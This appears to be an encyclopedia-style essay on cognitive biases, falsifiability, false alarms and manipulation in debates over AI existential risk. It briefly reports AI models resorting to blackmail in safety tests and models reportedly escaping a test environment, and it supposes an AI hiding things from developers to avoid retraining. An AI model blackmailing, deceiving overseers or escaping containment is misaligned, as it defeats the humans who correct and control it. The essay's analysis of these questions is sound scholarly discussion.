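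A bias explains how someone came to a belief, but not whether the belief is true. Yudkowsky gives the example of a novel about an asteroid destroying civilization. A critic can call the book immature, but only astronomy and the historical record can show how often asteroids hit the Earth.

Discovering a bias can still change how much weight an opinion deserves. Suppose Maria puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15%, then lowers it to 10% because her brother, an engineer, laughs at the idea. Later she realizes that he laughs at everything that frightens him and would have laughed whether or not the danger was real. His laughter wasn't evidence, so she should return to 15%, but she has no reason to go higher.

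Nor does knowing that a bias is present reveal which way it pushes. Davies and Roy-Stang describe several that could make people underrate or overrate the danger:

| Bias | How it could make AI seem too safe | How it could make AI seem too dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Availability heuristic | Nobody remembers an extinction | Someone has just seen a film about killer robots |
| Illusory truth effect (believing what one hears often) | Companies keep advertising their products as safe | Doomsday headlines keep appearing in a news feed |
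| Clustering illusion (seeing patterns in chance events) | A lucky run looks like steady progress on safety | A few unrelated mishaps look like a trend |
| Bandwagon effect (adopting popular views) | Friends play the risk down | Friends all consider AI an existential threat |

Their paper is a literature review. They suggest experiments that would test these predictions for AI, but did not run them.

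Yudkowsky thinks an accusation of bias is most useful when it brings the discussion back to the facts. For instance, someone who alleges the conjunction fallacy must list the details that make the scenario less likely. He worries more about people who learn enough psychology to find a bias in every argument they dislike, and tells readers to watch for this above all in themselves.

### Biases among advocates and builders

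Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. In a classic experiment by Peter Wason, people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sets of three. The rule was just that the numbers had to increase, but according to Davies and Roy-Stang, only 21% got it right. Someone who suspects "add two each time" and tries only sets like 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" every time and never learn that 1, 2, 50 fits too. An advocate who collects stories of AI systems misbehaving risks the same mistake unless they also ask how often such systems had the chance to misbehave and didn't.

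Advocates are also a selected group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 equally well-informed people study the argument for AI risk. A hundred of them put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, 300 put it at 10% and 600 put it at 2%, for an average of 7.2%. Half of the first group, a tenth of the second and a hundredth of the third then take jobs in AI safety. These 86 safety researchers give an average estimate of 21%, about three times the average for all 1,000, although nobody has reasoned badly. People who think AI is very dangerous may likewise avoid jobs building it, which would pull the average among those who do build it below the average for everyone.

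Arguments go through a similar selection. If people share alarming arguments more than dull ones, someone who learns about AI mostly from worried friends will hear few of the dull reasons for calm. Colleagues can then reinforce each other's views, but as in an information cascade, their agreement adds little evidence if they all got the argument from the same book.

Davies and Roy-Stang suggest writing down one's own reasons before learning what others think. They also propose an experiment to test whether listing reasons for a less popular option helps. Warning people about following the herd may not help, since such a warning didn't reduce herding in a study they cite on financial decisions.

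AI developers have biases too. Under stress and competition, people seem especially prone to overestimate how much control they have, a bad tendency in a race to release products. A 1989 analysis of 208 experiments found that people come to like things just by encountering them repeatedly, so engineers could grow comfortable with a system because they have worked with it for months. Software teams also tend to persist with failing projects. Comparing how many biases each side has can't settle whether AI is dangerous.

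### The charge that doom is unfalsifiable

Critics have also attacked the method behind the warnings. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book, whose central claim is that AI trained by methods like today's will develop alien goals and kill everyone once it is powerful enough. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about the weaker systems that come before superintelligence, without requiring a hostile superintelligence as proof.

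Barnett and colleagues say the book doesn't provide one. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behavior reveals little about a system's goals, because companies trained it to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning could make anyone look sinister. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence of a plot. They also argue that the bad behavior the book cites, such as blackmail in tests, looks human rather than alien. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer too.

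In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply on LessWrong, S.K. answers that no known AI could yet survive on its own or take over, so an AI with bad goals would gain nothing from trying, and both sides should expect to see no attempts. S.K. also doubts that human-like drives are reassuring, given that humans have committed genocide. A commenter on the essay adds that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, and that in such cases a logical argument is a legitimate reason for concern.

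The cookie comparison is weaker than it looks, because people have long experience of coworkers and none of superintelligence. But the critics are right that a result can't support a theory if the opposite result wouldn't have counted against it. An advocate who becomes more worried when a company's tests catch an AI in serious deception has to become less worried when the tests come back clean. Suppose the advocate thinks the tests are 60% likely to catch serious deception if current training methods tend to produce bad goals, and 30% likely if they don't. If the advocate starts out 20% confident that the methods tend to produce bad goals, catching deception should raise that to 33%, and a clean result should lower it to 12.5%.

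The same standard applies to optimists. Barnett and colleagues expect companies to find and fix problems as AI improves, and someone who agrees could treat every failure as one more problem to fix. Both views are hard to test, which is a reason not to hold either with great confidence, though either could still be true.

Both sides could say in advance what evidence would change their minds. An advocate might write, "I expect that by the end of 2028 an AI in ordinary use will hide something from its developers to avoid retraining. If nobody has found a case by then, I'll lower my estimate of the risk from 40% to 30%." OpenAI's models reportedly escaped from a test environment in July 2026. This is better evidence for a theory if its supporters predicted such escapes than if they adjusted the theory afterward.

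### Crying wolf

A critic may also point out that people have predicted disaster before. One respondent in the Rethink Priorities survey recalled writing a school or college paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed.

Fewer AI warnings have clearly failed than this suggests. OpenAI delayed releasing its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and no disaster followed when it came out, but the company had worried about misinformation and other misuse, not extinction. In 2023, a nonprofit called The Future Society proposed strict safeguards for models above a size that Meta had probably already exceeded without catastrophe. That threshold now looks too low. Still, asking for precautions is different from predicting disaster without them, even if audiences don't always notice the difference.

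Yudkowsky once put a 90% chance on AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, most likely in 2018. By 2008 he called this forecast "complete gibberish" because he had never had grounds for such a precise range. Whether the forecast failed depends on what counts as AI.

A warning with a date is easier to check, but if it gives a probability, one outcome can't prove it wrong. Someone who says there is a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is also saying there is a 90% chance of survival. If the decade passes safely, the odds that this person was right, compared with a critic who said 0.1%, are multiplied by 0.9 ÷ 0.999, so they fall by only about a tenth. Many listeners will still remember the warning as a false alarm.

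The history of failed doomsday predictions deserves some weight because it shows how readily people make them, although no one would survive to record a correct one. Successful prevention can also look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years fixing software that couldn't handle dates after 1999, and when little went wrong on January 1, 2000, many people concluded that the alarm had been unwarranted.

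Research on other hazards gives mixed evidence of how much harm false alarms do. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, Washington, where a siren wrongly announced in July 2020 that a dam had failed. Residents fled and jammed the roads. The system gave seven more false alarms over the next four years. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else had come. But the director of the town's senior center said the experience had left her staff better prepared.

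In laboratory experiments that Shlomo Breznitz published in 1984, researchers threatened people with painful shocks and then canceled them, and each false alarm made the warnings less credible. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by Simmons and Sutter, compared parts of the United States with different false alarm rates and, according to Nautilus, found more deaths and injuries where false alarms were more common. Yet a 2015 literature review found little sign that false alarms change how households respond to hurricanes, tornadoes and floods. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Most tornado warnings there are false alarms, as are about 75% nationally. Respondents were bad at estimating the false alarm rate, and those in areas with many false alarms were still among the most likely to take shelter.

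These people knew that tornadoes were real, and sheltering for a few minutes is little trouble. But the public has never seen an AI catastrophe, and slowing down AI could be expensive, so false alarms about AI may do more damage than false alarms about tornadoes.

False reassurance can also reduce trust. In an online experiment that Nautilus describes, participants used forecasts to decide how many points to spend on protection against extreme seasons. When forecasts often predicted extremes that never came, people spent less than they did with accurate forecasts. When forecasts often missed real extremes, people spent more, even after a "safe" forecast, because they had stopped believing it. An AI company that keeps having accidents after promising safety could lose trust in the same way.

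Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington found that false alarms made people less likely to follow weather warnings, as PreventionWeb reports. People trusted and followed the warnings more when they included a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Openness also helps agencies keep trust, according to UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023). An advocate could follow both practices by writing, "I think there is a 10% chance of this within ten years, so it probably won't happen. I want this law because 10% is far too high."

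### Correcting, exploiting and deceiving

Even an advocate who is right about the danger needs a reason to think that fitting the message to people's psychology is permissible. The usual worry is manipulation. Philosophers don't agree on what that is, but most of the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) fall into three groups:

- Manipulation bypasses reason. On one version, the influence is hidden. Alan Strudler counts it as manipulation if a tactic works only because the person is unaware of how it works. For Radim Belohrad, what the manipulator hides is their intention.
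- Manipulation is trickery. It leads people into false beliefs, misplaced attention or emotions that don't fit the situation. Robert Goodin asks whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the presumed will of the people it affects.
- Manipulation is pressure, such as nagging or guilt, that falls short of force.

Each account of manipulation fits some cases poorly. Nagging is manipulative but not hidden. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may add no information, yet they don't seem obviously manipulative. Fear of something dangerous is appropriate, so appealing to emotion can't be manipulative in itself.

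Every message has a frame. Some people cite this to defend framing, but it doesn't justify every frame an advocate might choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the analogy of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door to make the rival late for the interview.

The choice matters most for its effect on the audience's judgment. An advocate who describes the simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail, and explains that they were tests, may correct a distortion, because many people don't know that AI can pursue a goal against its users' wishes. An advocate who retells the same case every week to make it seem common is exploiting the illusory truth effect, even if each retelling is accurate. An advocate who leaves out that it was a test is deceiving people,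 even if every sentence is true.

Advocates can check a message by asking themselves four questions:

1. Would the audience object if they learned why I chose these words?
2. Do I accept this reason and share this emotion myself? The political theorist Keith Dowding makes this a condition of fair persuasion in a democracy.
3. Would I accept the same technique from an AI company arguing the opposite?
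4. Have I made it embarrassing or costly to say no, for reasons unrelated to the danger?

The first question identifies hidden tactics but not open pressure. A parent who hears "If you loved your children, you'd sign" knows what the speaker is doing, so the fourth question is needed. The first question can also be too strict, since some people will resent any attempt to persuade them. An objection matters most when the person would have decided differently had they known what the speaker was doing.

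### Four hard cases

An advocate can honestly mention a remedy to people who dismissed the evidence of a danger because they felt helpless. The remedy isn't evidence that the danger is real, so it may seem suspicious if hearing about it makes them believe in the danger more, but it removes an obstacle to considering the evidence. The advocate can explain this openly: "I'm telling you what we can do because this subject makes people feel powerless." Few listeners would object. Mentioning a remedy becomes deception if the advocate says a law would prevent catastrophe while privately thinking it would barely help.

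**Telling one vivid story** may lead listeners to judge from it how often such things happen. Suppose an AI blackmailed someone in 5 of 1,000 test runs. Listeners who hear about only one of those runs might feel cheated when they learn about the other 995, and less so if the AI had blackmailed someone in 800 runs. The advocate should give the rate if it is known, and say how they found the case. If the story would lose its effect once people knew the rate, the advocate was using it to exploit them.

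**Leading with jobs while caring chiefly about extinction.** This is the hardest of the four. On Belohrad's account, presenting oneself as a defender of workers is manipulative if one's real aim is to stop superintelligence. But political alliances often include people who support a law for different reasons, and nobody expects them all to list their motives. A campaigner who thinks AI will destroy jobs, cares about that, and proposes a law that would protect workers can reasonably put jobs first.

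The omission matters more if the hidden aim changes what people are agreeing to. Suppose a campaigner collects signatures for "protecting jobs from AI," then presents them to legislators as support for a ban on superintelligence. Many signers would have good reason to object. The campaigner could have avoided this by adding, "My greatest fear is that AI could escape human control, and I'd support this law for that reason too." Fewer people may sign after hearing that. But if the campaigner leaves it out because they expect it to make people refuse, they have failed the first test. They should also answer honestly whenever someone asks what worries them most, and never invent a concern for workers.

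Advocates might state less certainty than they have to avoid sounding like fanatics. For example, an advocate who puts the risk at 95% might say "there's a serious chance." The phrase is literally true, but the advocate knows that most listeners will take it to mean something well below 95%. This is mildly deceptive, and it can backfire if someone finds the real number in an old interview.

The advocate can be modest without being misleading. If they lower their estimate because well-informed people disagree with them, the lower figure is what they really believe, and they can give both: "My own reasoning points to 90%, but so many experts disagree that I'd bet on something nearer 50%." They can also argue from the listener's estimate, as long as they make that clear: "I think the risk is much higher, but even at your 5%, we should test these systems before anyone releases them."
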